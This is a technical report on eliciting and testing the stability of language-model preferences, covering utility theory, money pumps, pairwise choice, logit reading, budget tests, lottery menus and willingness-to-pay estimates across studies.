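# Eliciting stable preferences from large language models across domains of choice

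## What would it mean for a language model to have a stable preference?

A large language model is a program that continues text. People now use these models to make choices as well as to write. To study those choices, researchers offer a model pairs of options, such as two investments or two states of the world, and record which one it picks. From many picks they infer a ranking, much as an economist infers a shopper's tastes from her receipts. The ranking is of little use unless it stays roughly the same when researchers reword the question or ask it in another setting. What counts as stable depends partly on how a model produces its answers.

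### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and writes its reply one token at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program running the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is.

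Suppose a question permits only "A" or "B", and no other token has a score worth counting. The probability of A then depends on the gap between the two logits, u(A) and u(B), and on the temperature τ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / τ))

If a model assigns a logit of 2 to A and 1 to B, it picks A about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking A approaches 100%. At any temperature above zero, a user can ask the same question twice and get different answers even though the model has not changed.

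In practice, some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is changes in server traffic. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. This can change a one-letter answer only when the two logits are almost equal. Such a near tie is one case of near indifference, where the chooser values two options almost equally and a small disturbance can reverse the choice.

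### Preference, utility and three requirements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. This report uses a less demanding definition for language models, in which a preference is a pattern in a model's choices that ranks some options above others, whether or not the model experiences anything.

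A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If a model picks a government bond over a share fund and the share fund over a lottery ticket, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe its ranking. So do 300, 20 and 1, because only the order counts. To measure how much more the model prefers the bond, a researcher needs further evidence, such as choices between gambles. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) found in a set of portfolio choices that the order of a model's preferences stayed fairly stable while their strength did not.

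Some sets of choices admit no such numbers. An ordinary utility function exists only if the preferences meet two requirements, completeness and transitivity.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People's preferences are often incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, where a person may be unable to say which she prefers but would not call them equal either. A forced-choice question, in which the model must pick an option and may not abstain or declare a tie, hides such gaps because the model has to answer even when it cannot rank the options.

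Researchers therefore look for completeness indirectly, and in different ways. Buchanan and Foster measure how much probability a model puts on the permitted answers rather than on other tokens. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) look at how decisively a model chooses and how consistent its choice is across different framings. A model could put all its probability on the permitted answers and still choose between them indecisively or change its choice with the framing.

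Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, someone who prefers a bond to shares and shares to a lottery ticket must also prefer the bond to the lottery ticket. Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model cannot violate this within a single prompt, because its logits are numbers and numbers can always be ranked. A researcher can test transitivity only across separate prompts, by asking about A and B, then B and C, then A and C, and checking whether one ranking accounts for all three answers.

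The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option leave the relative preference between the original two unchanged. If a saver prefers a bond to a share fund, they should still prefer it when a worse bond is added to the list. When choices vary from one draw to the next, the odds of picking one original option over the other should stay the same. For example, a model that picks the bond over the share fund 80% of the time favours it four to one. If a third option then takes 10% of the picks, the bond should get 72% and the share fund 18%, which is still four to one.

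This last requirement is open to dispute because a menu can carry information. The 2019 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a polite dinner guest. She takes nothing when the choice is between the last apple in the basket and nothing, but she takes the apple when an orange is also on offer, since she no longer deprives anyone of the last piece of fruit. Her choices violate the requirement but are reasonable. Buchanan and Foster guard against such cases by adding only options with a lower expected return and a higher risk than both of the others, which makes a sensible reason to change one's mind much less likely.

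### Stated and revealed preferences

A model's stated preference is what it says it values when asked in general terms, and its revealed preference is what its choices in concrete cases imply it values. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the two using pairs of prompts. In one example, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational roles, and the concrete prompts have the model fill in "she" or "he" after a sentence about a nurse and after one about an engineer. If a model answers yes to the general question but makes the nurse a woman and the engineer a man, its stated and revealed preferences differ.

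Usage of "stated" and "revealed" varies. Mazeika and colleagues call their method one of stated preferences because they ask the model outright which of two outcomes it would prefer. By the definitions above, many of those answers count as revealed preferences, since each concerns a particular case. The contrast is also weaker for a language model than for a shopper, who can tell an interviewer one thing and buy another. Both kinds of answer from a model are just text, unless the model has been connected to an account and can spend real money.

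### Five things that "stable" can mean

Stability is the degree to which a preference stays the same under repetition, rewording, a different method or a different context. A claim that a model's preferences are stable might therefore mean any of the following:

- The model gives the same answer when the identical question comes again.
- The answer survives a change of wording, or a change in the order of the options.
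- Another elicitation method, such as asking for a rating or a price in place of a pick, yields the same ranking.
- The same attitude shows up in another domain, so that a model that avoids risk with savings also avoids it with medical treatments.
- What the model later does, for instance when it carries out a task, agrees with what it chose under questioning.

Passing one test of stability does not guarantee passing another. Suppose a model's logits have two components, a lean of 1 towards bonds over shares and a pull of 3 towards whichever option is listed first. The gap is then 4 in favour of bonds when bonds come first, and 2 in favour of shares when shares come first. At a temperature near zero, the model passes the repetition test perfectly in either order, but it always picks the first option. At temperature 1, it picks bonds 98% of the time when they come first and 12% of the time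 when they come second. The model does lean towards bonds, but testing only one order gives a badly wrong idea of how much.

A failure lower down the list is harder to interpret. Buchanan and Foster note that people's attitudes to risk are not consistent across domains, so a model that treats savings and surgery differently is not unusual, and perhaps not unreasonable. Disagreement between two methods may be harder still to interpret, because some psychologists hold that people often construct a preference when asked for it, under the influence of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with the more usual one, in which an overall preference follows from preferences the person already has about particular aspects of the options. If something similar to construction happens in language models, two methods may disagree because the model had no settled ranking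 for them to find, rather than because they measured one poorly.

### What instability costs someone who delegates

Someone who delegates decisions to a model cannot specify in advance what she wants in every case. Buchanan and Foster argue that when her aims conflict, no choice is correct in the abstract, and that she is delegating the authority to choose. The model's default then fills the gap in her instructions. If that default is stable, she can find out whether she dislikes it and correct it. If it changes with the order in which options are listed, she can infer little about today's decision from last month's test, and whoever writes the list gains some influence over where her money goes.

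This may harm her even when the model is nearly indifferent, because options that are almost equal in the model's ranking may be far apart in hers.

Economists and philosophers have a standard illustration of how inconsistent choices can cost money, the money pump. It needs a chooser whose preferences run in a circle, and such a circle can come out of a rule that looks sensible. Take three funds. Fund A has an expected return of 5.0% and the lowest risk, fund B returns 5.6% with somewhat more risk, and fund C returns 6.2% with the most. The chooser ignores any difference in return smaller than one percentage point and takes the safer fund. When the difference is larger, it takes the higher return. So it prefers A to B and B to C. Between A and C the difference is 1.2 points, and there it prefers C. (The philosopher Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, builds a cycle of the same shape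 from cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar.)

Suppose the chooser holds fund A and $100 in cash, and is willing to pay $1 for any swap to a fund it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Fund A | $100 |
| 1 | Fund A and $1 | Fund C | $99 |
| 2 | Fund C and $1 | Fund B | $98 |
| 3 | Fund B and $1 | Fund A | $97 |

After three trades, each an improvement by its own rule, the chooser holds the fund it started with and is $3 poorer. After 33 such rounds, it has fund A and $1. Buchanan and Foster observe that when the chooser is a model acting for someone else, the person who delegated the choice bears the loss.

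The argument works only if the chooser will pay something for every swap, however many it has already made, and considers each offer in isolation. A chooser that knows all three offers in advance can escape this pump by reasoning backwards. It would trade B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would really mean giving up C for A and paying two more dollars. It prefers C to A, so it stops after the first trade, $1 poorer but holding a fund it likes better than the one it had. Gustafsson grants this, but constructs other pumps that he argues work even against a chooser with foresight. He also rejects the reply that a chooser could escape by making a plan and sticking to it. He aims to prove that cyclic preferences are irrational. Losing money to a better-informed party need not be a sign of irrationality, so his proof requires that the exploiter know nothing the chooser doesn't.

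The strict conditions matter less to someone who delegates choices to a model, because her worry is more practical. A model that sees one offer at a time, with no record of earlier ones, is in the position the simple pump requires, and a counterparty who knows more than the model is a common risk in trading. He can profit even if the model's preferences don't form a cycle. For example, he could exploit the invented model that leans towards whichever option comes first, if that lean outweighs a $1 fee per trade. He offers it shares for bonds, listing shares first, then bonds for shares, listing bonds first. The model ends up with its original holdings after paying him $2.

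Immunity to money pumps, however, doesn't guarantee that a model's preferences are good. A model that always ranked the riskiest fund highest would be perfectly transitive, so no one could pump it, but it would manage a pension terribly.

### The "as if" reading

When a utility function fits a model's choices well, the model chooses as if it were consulting that function, but the fit doesn't show that anything inside the model works like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes choosers with states of mind, such as people, from choosers without them, such as machines. If a chooser has no states of mind, one can speak only of preferences reconstructed from its choices.

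A system can make consistent choices without weighing outcomes. For example, a program that always picks the option whose description comes first in the alphabet makes complete and transitive choices. These choices respect the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a utility function fits them without error, and they stay the same when the options are reordered. But rewording the descriptions can change the program's ranking, even if the outcomes they describe are the same.

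Reading a model's logits directly, which researchers can do for some models, also does not settle whether the model has a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster prove that choosing by softmax is mathematically the same as choosing by a random utility model, a statistical model in which each choice goes to the option with the highest utility after random noise is added. The proof holds for any logits, including those of a model that responds only to the letter A. Because the architecture does not guarantee consistency, they treat it as something to test.

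Mazeika and colleagues make a stronger claim, that value systems have emerged in the models they tested "in a meaningful sense". They put 500 written outcomes to 23 models and found that the larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. They also argue that the models contain internal representations of utility. The good fit is evidence that the answers are not just noise, but it does not by itself show that the models have value systems, because a program that chose alphabetically would fit even better. The claim about internal representations could support that conclusion, since it concerns what happens inside the model, but it has to be judged on its own evidence.

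For most intended uses, the "as if" reading is enough. A person who lets a model manage her savings needs to know what it will choose next week, with real money and a differently worded instruction. A fitted utility function can help if it predicts choices it wasn't fitted to, whatever mechanism produces them.

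## How do researchers draw preferences out of a language model?

A fitted utility function depends on both the model and the questions it was asked. An elicitation protocol is the full procedure for obtaining a preference, which covers the wording of the questions, the answer format, the permitted answers, the order of the options and the number of repetitions. Most protocols for language models come from economics and psychology, where researchers developed them for people. Each relies on some assumption to turn a model's answers into a ranking or a price, and usually still produces a number when that assumption is false.

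### Choices between pairs

The simplest protocol is a forced choice between two options. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question ten times at a temperature of 1, then swap the order of the two options and ask ten more times. If a model picks a kayak over a horse in 14 of the 20 answers, its observed probability of preferring the kayak is 70%.

A statistical model then looks for the set of utilities that best accounts for all these percentages together. The Bradley–Terry model uses this formula:

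P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

A utility gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The kayak's 70% corresponds to a gap of about 0.85.

The Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

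Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the mean for x is higher by 1. If each variance is 0.5, the model picks x with 84% probability. If each variance is 2, the probability drops to 69%. The Thurstone model can therefore represent outcomes that get inconsistent answers, whereas Bradley–Terry assumes the same amount of noise for every outcome.

In both models, the noise sets the unit of measurement. A large gap means the language model reliably picks x over y, but not necessarily that it strongly prefers x. For example, a chooser that always takes the cheaper of two identical rooms, even when the difference is one cent, would show a very large gap.

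Comparing every pair of outcomes soon takes too many queries. The 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' main experiment form 124,750 pairs, which at 20 answers each would take about 2.5 million queries per model. The researchers instead start with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit a first set of utilities. They then add pairs whose fitted utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, and fit again. They report that this method predicts choices more accurately than picking pairs at random with the same number of queries. It also oversamples near ties, so the model's answers to a repeated question vary more in this sample than they would across all pairs.

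If researchers average the results for the two orders, a model that always picks the first option scores 50% on every pair, just as an indifferent model would. They can distinguish these cases only by keeping the results for each order separate. Forced choice also does not let a model express a tie, which a protocol with a neutral answer could reveal.

### Reading the logits

For an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, a researcher does not need to run the same prompt repeatedly. Buchanan and Foster end their prompt with the words "I choose Option", run the model once, and record the logits of the tokens for A and B. These logits determine the choice probabilities. As noted earlier, softmax sampling matches a random utility model if the noise has a particular distribution.

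Suppose a chooser adds noise to each option's logit and takes the option with the higher total. Option A has logit u(A) and totals u(A) + τε(A), while option B has logit u(B) and totals u(B) + τε(B), where τ is the temperature. The noise terms ε(A) and ε(B) are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)). If d is the gap between the logits divided by the temperature, (u(A) − u(B)) / τ, the chooser picks A whenever ε(B) is smaller than ε(A) + d.

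If ε(A) takes the value z, the probability that ε(B) falls below z + d is exp(−e^(−d) · e^(−z)). Multiplying by the density of z, which is e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)), and adding up over all values of z gives

P(A) = ∫ e^(−z) · exp(−(1 + e^(−d)) · e^(−z)) dz

Substituting t = e^(−z) turns this into an integral from zero to infinity that has a simple solution:

P(A) = ∫ exp(−(1 + e^(−d)) · t) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

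This is the softmax formula for two options, and the same argument works for more than two. It is also the Bradley–Terry formula, with each option's logit divided by the temperature as its utility. An economist who studies people has to assume a distribution for the noise and then infer the utilities. With an open-weight model, the software's sampling rule determines the noise distribution, and the researcher can read the utilities directly from the logits.

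Providers of closed models usually return only text, so Buchanan and Foster ask these models each question many times and estimate the probabilities from the answers. The exception is when a provider also reports the probabilities of the first token, as Google did in their study. Repeated sampling works well only when the model is close to indifferent. With a gap of 8 at temperature 1, a model picks A 99.97% of the time, so 100 answers will most likely all be A. The same is true with a gap of 12, so the researcher could not tell the two gaps apart.

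Reading logits makes a model's bias towards a position easy to subtract, though it does not remove the bias. Buchanan and Foster present every menu in both orders and take half the difference between the two A-minus-B gaps. The invented model has a gap of 4 with bonds first and 2 with shares first, so its preference for bonds is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The correction is exact only if the position bias is equally strong in both orders.

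A more basic worry is that the first token may not be the answer. A chat model can begin with an apology or a remark about the question, and the scores for A and B then describe replies it was unlikely to give. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers on multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote. The mismatch was worst when a sensitive topic made refusal likely. First-token probabilities were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) documented a similar mismatch in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that written answers generally score better on a standard knowledge test.

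Those models are old, but the check is still necessary. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted letters, by Buchanan and Foster's measure of completeness.

Preferences are harder to elicit from models that reason before they answer, because the first token only begins a chain of thought. Buchanan and Foster left such models out. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, report that users can no longer switch off reasoning in several frontier models. Researchers have to sample final answers from these models. The equivalence with Gumbel noise holds for each sampled token, but little follows from it about a choice made after a thousand tokens.

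### Budget tests

In a budget test, researchers ask a model to divide an income between goods, then repeat the question at different prices. Two of the model's answers can contradict each other, even though neither could be wrong on its own. Suppose a model has 10 to spend on two goods in each of two rounds.

| Round | Prices | Model buys | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other round's bundle |
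|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

In round 1 the model bought (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) and kept 2 in change, which reveals a strict preference for (2, 4). In round 2 it bought (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) with change left over, which reveals the opposite preference. Both inferences assume that more of a good is always better, since otherwise the change might be worthless. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases obeys the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function accounts for all of them.

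Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly purchases break the rule. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as a strict preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost less than e times what the model spent. In the example, the model spent 10 each time and the other bundle cost 8, so the two preferences count as strict, and contradict each other, only when e is above 0.8. The index is the largest e that leaves no contradiction, which here is 0.8.

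The score can be interpreted in terms of money. Under any well-behaved utility function, one of the two bundles must be at least as good as the other. If it is (4, 2), the model could have done just as well in round 1 by spending 8. If it is (2, 4), the model could have done just as well in round 2 by spending 8. Either way, it wasted 20% of its budget in at least one round. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) shows more generally that a chooser with a score of 0.9 could have reached the same utility in some round by spending almost 10% less.

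*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a model can score 1 on the index even though its choices break the axiom, when a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget. For example, suppose the model has 11 to spend in round 2 and buys (4, 3). It still rejects (2, 4), which costs 8. But (4, 3) would have cost exactly 10 in round 1, so the round 1 purchase reveals only that (2, 4) is at least as good as (4, 3). The two choices contradict each other, but any e below 1 removes the contradiction, so the index is still 1.

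*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this test to language models and computed a score from 25 decisions in each domain. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) extended it to opinions. Seror used five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society, with answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one of 100 listed sets of five answers, all of which satisfied a constraint that worked like a budget. With weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for example, a model had to give up two points of agreement elsewhere to add one point on the first question. Since the best answer to a moral question need not be the highest, Seror also varied which end of the scale he counted from, so in some rounds a model had to choose between agreeing more on one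 question and agreeing less on another. He listed the options because models often got the arithmetic wrong when they had to meet a constraint themselves.

Seror compared each model's score with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. This comparison matters because the score depends partly on the design. If no two budgets overlap in a way that makes contradictory choices possible, even a random chooser scores 1. Of 39 models he tested in October 2024, seven did better than 95% of the random choosers. Some of the others had picked "Option 1" in every round, which is equivalent to picking at random when the lists are random. A poor score does not prove that a model has inconsistent values, because the 100 options may not have included the answers it would have preferred.

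Like the program that chooses alphabetically, a model can pass a budget test by following a mechanical rule. A model that always spent its whole income on the first good in the list would score a perfect 1 as long as the order stayed the same.

### Lotteries and switching points

To measure a model's attitude to risk, a researcher can hold a gamble fixed and vary a sure payment until the model changes its choice. Mikaelson and colleagues offered a choice between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens (a play currency) and a sure amount, which they varied from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. They asked each of the eleven questions 50 times.

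The switching point gives the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model values as much as the gamble. If a model prefers the gamble to 7 tokens but prefers 8 tokens to the gamble, its certainty equivalent is about 7.5. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so the model's risk premium, the expected payoff it gives up to avoid the uncertainty, is about 2.5 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues divide the premium by the spread of the gamble, which lets them compare gambles over money, computer processors and other goods.

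The gaps between the sure amounts limit the precision of the estimate. A risk-neutral model is indifferent when the sure amount is 10. If it takes the sure payment there, its switch falls between 9 and 10, and its certainty equivalent appears to be about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat a value of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality.

The method assumes a single switching point. A model that takes a sure 7, refuses a sure 8 and takes a sure 9 doesn't have one, but fitting a curve to its answers will still produce one. A model can also keep its answers consistent with one another more easily if it sees all eleven questions together rather than one at a time. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens between these two presentations, while those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not change.

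Even a stable switching point has more than one possible explanation. A model may take the sure 8 because it avoids risk, or because it places little value on a second ten tokens once it has the first ten. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these explanations. They also used only even odds. People often treat small probabilities differently from moderate ones, and a series of coin flips might not reveal this in someone who buys both insurance and lottery tickets.

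Researchers measure patience in much the same way. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the choices to find the later amount that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that amount is $1,500 for a delay of a year, the model discounts money by a third over the year. The main analysis includes only models whose answers gave a consistent discount curve.

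### Money values inferred from choices

Few real choices vary in one respect at a time. A hotel room has a view, a floor and a cancellation policy as well as a price, and researchers can estimate what each is worth to a model from its choices between whole rooms. They assume that the utility of a room is a sum in which each attribute has its own coefficient, and find the coefficients that best explain the choices. The amount a chooser would pay for an attribute, its willingness to pay, is then

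willingness to pay = −(coefficient of the attribute) / (coefficient of price)

Suppose a harbour view adds 0.6 to utility and each extra Hong Kong dollar in price subtracts 0.002. The view is then worth HK$300, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.002, because a price increase of that size cancels its benefit. The unit of utility drops out of this ratio, so values can be compared between models even when some choose more noisily than others. Buchanan and Foster obtain their measure of risk aversion from a similar ratio, with expected return in place of price.

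Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, applied the method to hotel rooms in Hong Kong. They took the attributes from a study of human guests that Masiero and colleagues had published in 2015, formed all 480 possible rooms, and paired them at random into 240 dilemmas. The prompt cast the model as an assistant to a user who relied on it for every decision, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. All the main experiments ran at a temperature of zero. With no information about the user, the first run gave these values in Hong Kong dollars per night:

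| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

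The choices make economic sense, because every amenity has a positive value and a higher price makes a room less likely to be chosen. But the human guests valued the view most, while all three models put the most value on the club and much less on the view. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a scale, and a model can serve a given traveller well without matching them.

The fitted formula explained Gemini's choices best (a fit of 0.92 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over ignoring the attributes), then GPT-4o's (0.80) and Llama's (0.63). The values were less stable where the fit was worse. When the researchers swapped the two rooms in every dilemma, the value of the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama and rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o, but only moved from HK$264 to HK$241 for Gemini. Across three rewordings of the room descriptions, Gemini's values stayed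 close together, while Llama's spread widely and some were below zero. Quoting prices in US dollars made little difference overall. Raising the temperature to 0.7 didn't shift the typical values much either, though Llama's varied most from run to run.

The length of a description affected every model's valuations. Removing the explanation that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails cut the club's value roughly in half. Adding two sentences about famous people's boats and sunsets over the water nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. Part of the effect is reasonable, since a club known to serve breakfast is worth more than one the guest knows nothing about, but the increase from mentioning the boats is hard to justify.

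Information about the user changed the values much more. Adding three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room multiplied the value of the club by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10.1 for Gemini. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's implied value for the club reached HK$92,562.

That last figure should not be taken as a price. Rooms in the experiment cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so the prices in any one choice differed by at most HK$1,600. Any value above that, including two of Llama's in the table, extrapolates beyond the choices used to calculate it. The enormous values most likely arose because price had almost no effect on the model's choices, which makes the denominator of the ratio almost zero. Gemini's HK$92,562 can reasonably be read as a sign that it nearly always chose the room with the club, whatever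 the price.

Reusens and colleagues describe three ways in which the method breaks down altogether:

- Small models often chose by position. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first room, so its choices contained no information about the attributes. The researchers left it and three other small models out of the results.
- A model can be too consistent. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheapest room every time. Price alone then predicts every choice perfectly, and the statistical model cannot settle on coefficients because larger ones always fit a little better.
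- The price coefficient can come out positive. With the business traveller and three expensive past choices together, Gemini appeared to prefer higher prices, and every amenity therefore had a negative value.

In the student case, the method fails even though Gemini followed its instructions almost exactly. A researcher who saw only the failed estimate might conclude that Gemini had no coherent preferences, when it had applied a very simple rule.

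### Questionnaires and self-ratings

Researchers can ask for a preference directly with a questionnaire, which requires no statistical model. *Artificial Finance* (2025) adapts 14 items from an existing survey of people. In several, the language model reads a description of a lottery and completes a statement about the most it would pay to play. In others, the lottery has possible losses, and the model states what it would pay to avoid it. The answer is a dollar amount, though asking for one directly has its own wording problems.

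Questionnaires are easy to run, and they can cover attitudes that are hard to turn into a choice between two options. Researchers who use them assume that what a model writes about its preferences matches how it chooses. Seror's experiment allows a comparison because each model answered the five moral questions both under constraints and freely. He used the constrained choices to estimate each model's ideal answer to each question, meaning the answer that gave the model the highest utility. The models' free answers tended to express less agreement than their estimated ideals with three practices: using personal data without consent, restricting individual autonomy and letting machines make moral decisions. Seror interprets this as caution about endorsing such practices directly.

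The gap may come from partly random choices. The estimated ideals of the seven most consistent models mostly lay between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Because Seror's constraints run in every direction, a model that chose at random would also average about 2.5. A model that firmly disagreed when it could answer freely, but chose partly at random from lists of 100 options, would show much the same gap without holding anything back.

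### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these methods can mistake a systematic error for a preference, because errors that always go in the same direction do not average out over many questions as random ones do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, address this by estimating preferences and decision errors together from the same choices. They have language models play games in which players share a resource or contribute to a common fund. Besides utility, their statistical model includes several flaws in how a player decides, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating its previous action and occasionally acting at random. A language model that takes too much from a shared resource may then turn out to be short-sighted rather than selfish. The added flexibility can also make the results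 ambiguous, because different mixtures of selfishness and short-sightedness can produce similar play.

In another approach, researchers elicit a belief (such as the probability that a patient is ill) separately from a decision (such as whether to treat), so that they can tell a mistaken belief from an unusual preference.

| Method | Output | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between pairs | A utility for each option | One ranking plus random noise explains all the choices | Always picking the first option looks like indifference |
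| Reading logits | Exact probabilities of the permitted answers | The first token is the model's answer | The model would have refused, commented or reasoned first |
| Budget test | A consistency score from 0 to 1 | More of each good is better (Seror's version relaxes this) | A mechanical rule can earn a perfect score |
| Lottery menu | A certainty equivalent and a risk premium | The model switches once | Dislike of risk looks the same as low value for extra money |
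| Values inferred from choices | A price for each attribute | Attributes add up, and price always counts against an option | Values explode when price hardly matters |
| Questionnaire | A rating or a stated price | The model's description of its preferences matches its choices | General answers differ from concrete choices |
| Separate belief and decision | A probability and an action | The model acts on the belief it reports | The reported belief plays no part in the decision |

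## Do a model's choices fit one consistent ranking?

A single ranking usually matches which of two options a model picks more often. It does much worse at explaining how often the model picks that option, and some models make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can fit.

### The case for one ranking

The best evidence for a single ranking comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They drew random groups of three from their 500 outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the probability was below 1%. Choosing by coin toss would give a circular result 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

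Larger models' choices fit a utility function better, and these models also treated gambles more consistently. The utility they gave a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes.

The claim that models contain internal representations of utility is based on probes, which are simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processes a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes accounted for choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. So the information is present inside the model, but this does not show that the model uses it to choose. Descriptions of an asteroid impact and a new kayak differ in many ways, and a probe could pick up on how pleasant the words are. Altering the internal activity and checking whether the choices change as predicted would provide stronger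 evidence.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. A 2026 replication also found a good fit, with an accuracy of 0.944 on held-out choices. There is less support in newer models for the idea that consistency grows with size.

A ranking that fits well can also produce unreliable numbers. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got this figure by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

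U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). When a is 1, a gap of 2.3 between the b values gives a rate of ten to one. When a is 0.25, a gap of 0.58 gives the same rate. The less the number of lives affects the model's choices, the more the exchange rate magnifies a small difference between countries. The same problem produced a price of HK$92,562 for access to a hotel club. The prompt also asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, which a model could read as asking which piece of news is better rather than whom to save.

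### A stricter requirement

A model can avoid circular choices and still not choose as if it had one ranking and some noise. Suppose it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If one ranking explains these choices, A is further above C than B is, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity. A model that picks A over C only 65% of the time falls 15 points short, even though its choices aren't circular.

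Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measured these shortfalls in seven open-weight models. They used four tasks, each with 50 items:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, using cases from the Moral Machine, an experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars
- which of two US cities has more people
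- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, under four wordings and in both orders, with randomly drawn letters as labels. The researchers then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a chooser with a single noisy ranking. They assumed only that an option is chosen more often the further it ranks above its rival, without specifying a formula for the noise. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the model's answers fell further short of fitting one ranking than the simulated answers did. This gap remained when the researchers analysed one wording and one order at a time, so the effects of wording and order cannot explain it.

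The excess varied widely. With wording and order fixed, it was typically 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many comparisons, even a trivial departure from a single ranking can be statistically significant.

In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete, so no single ranking fits all three choices.

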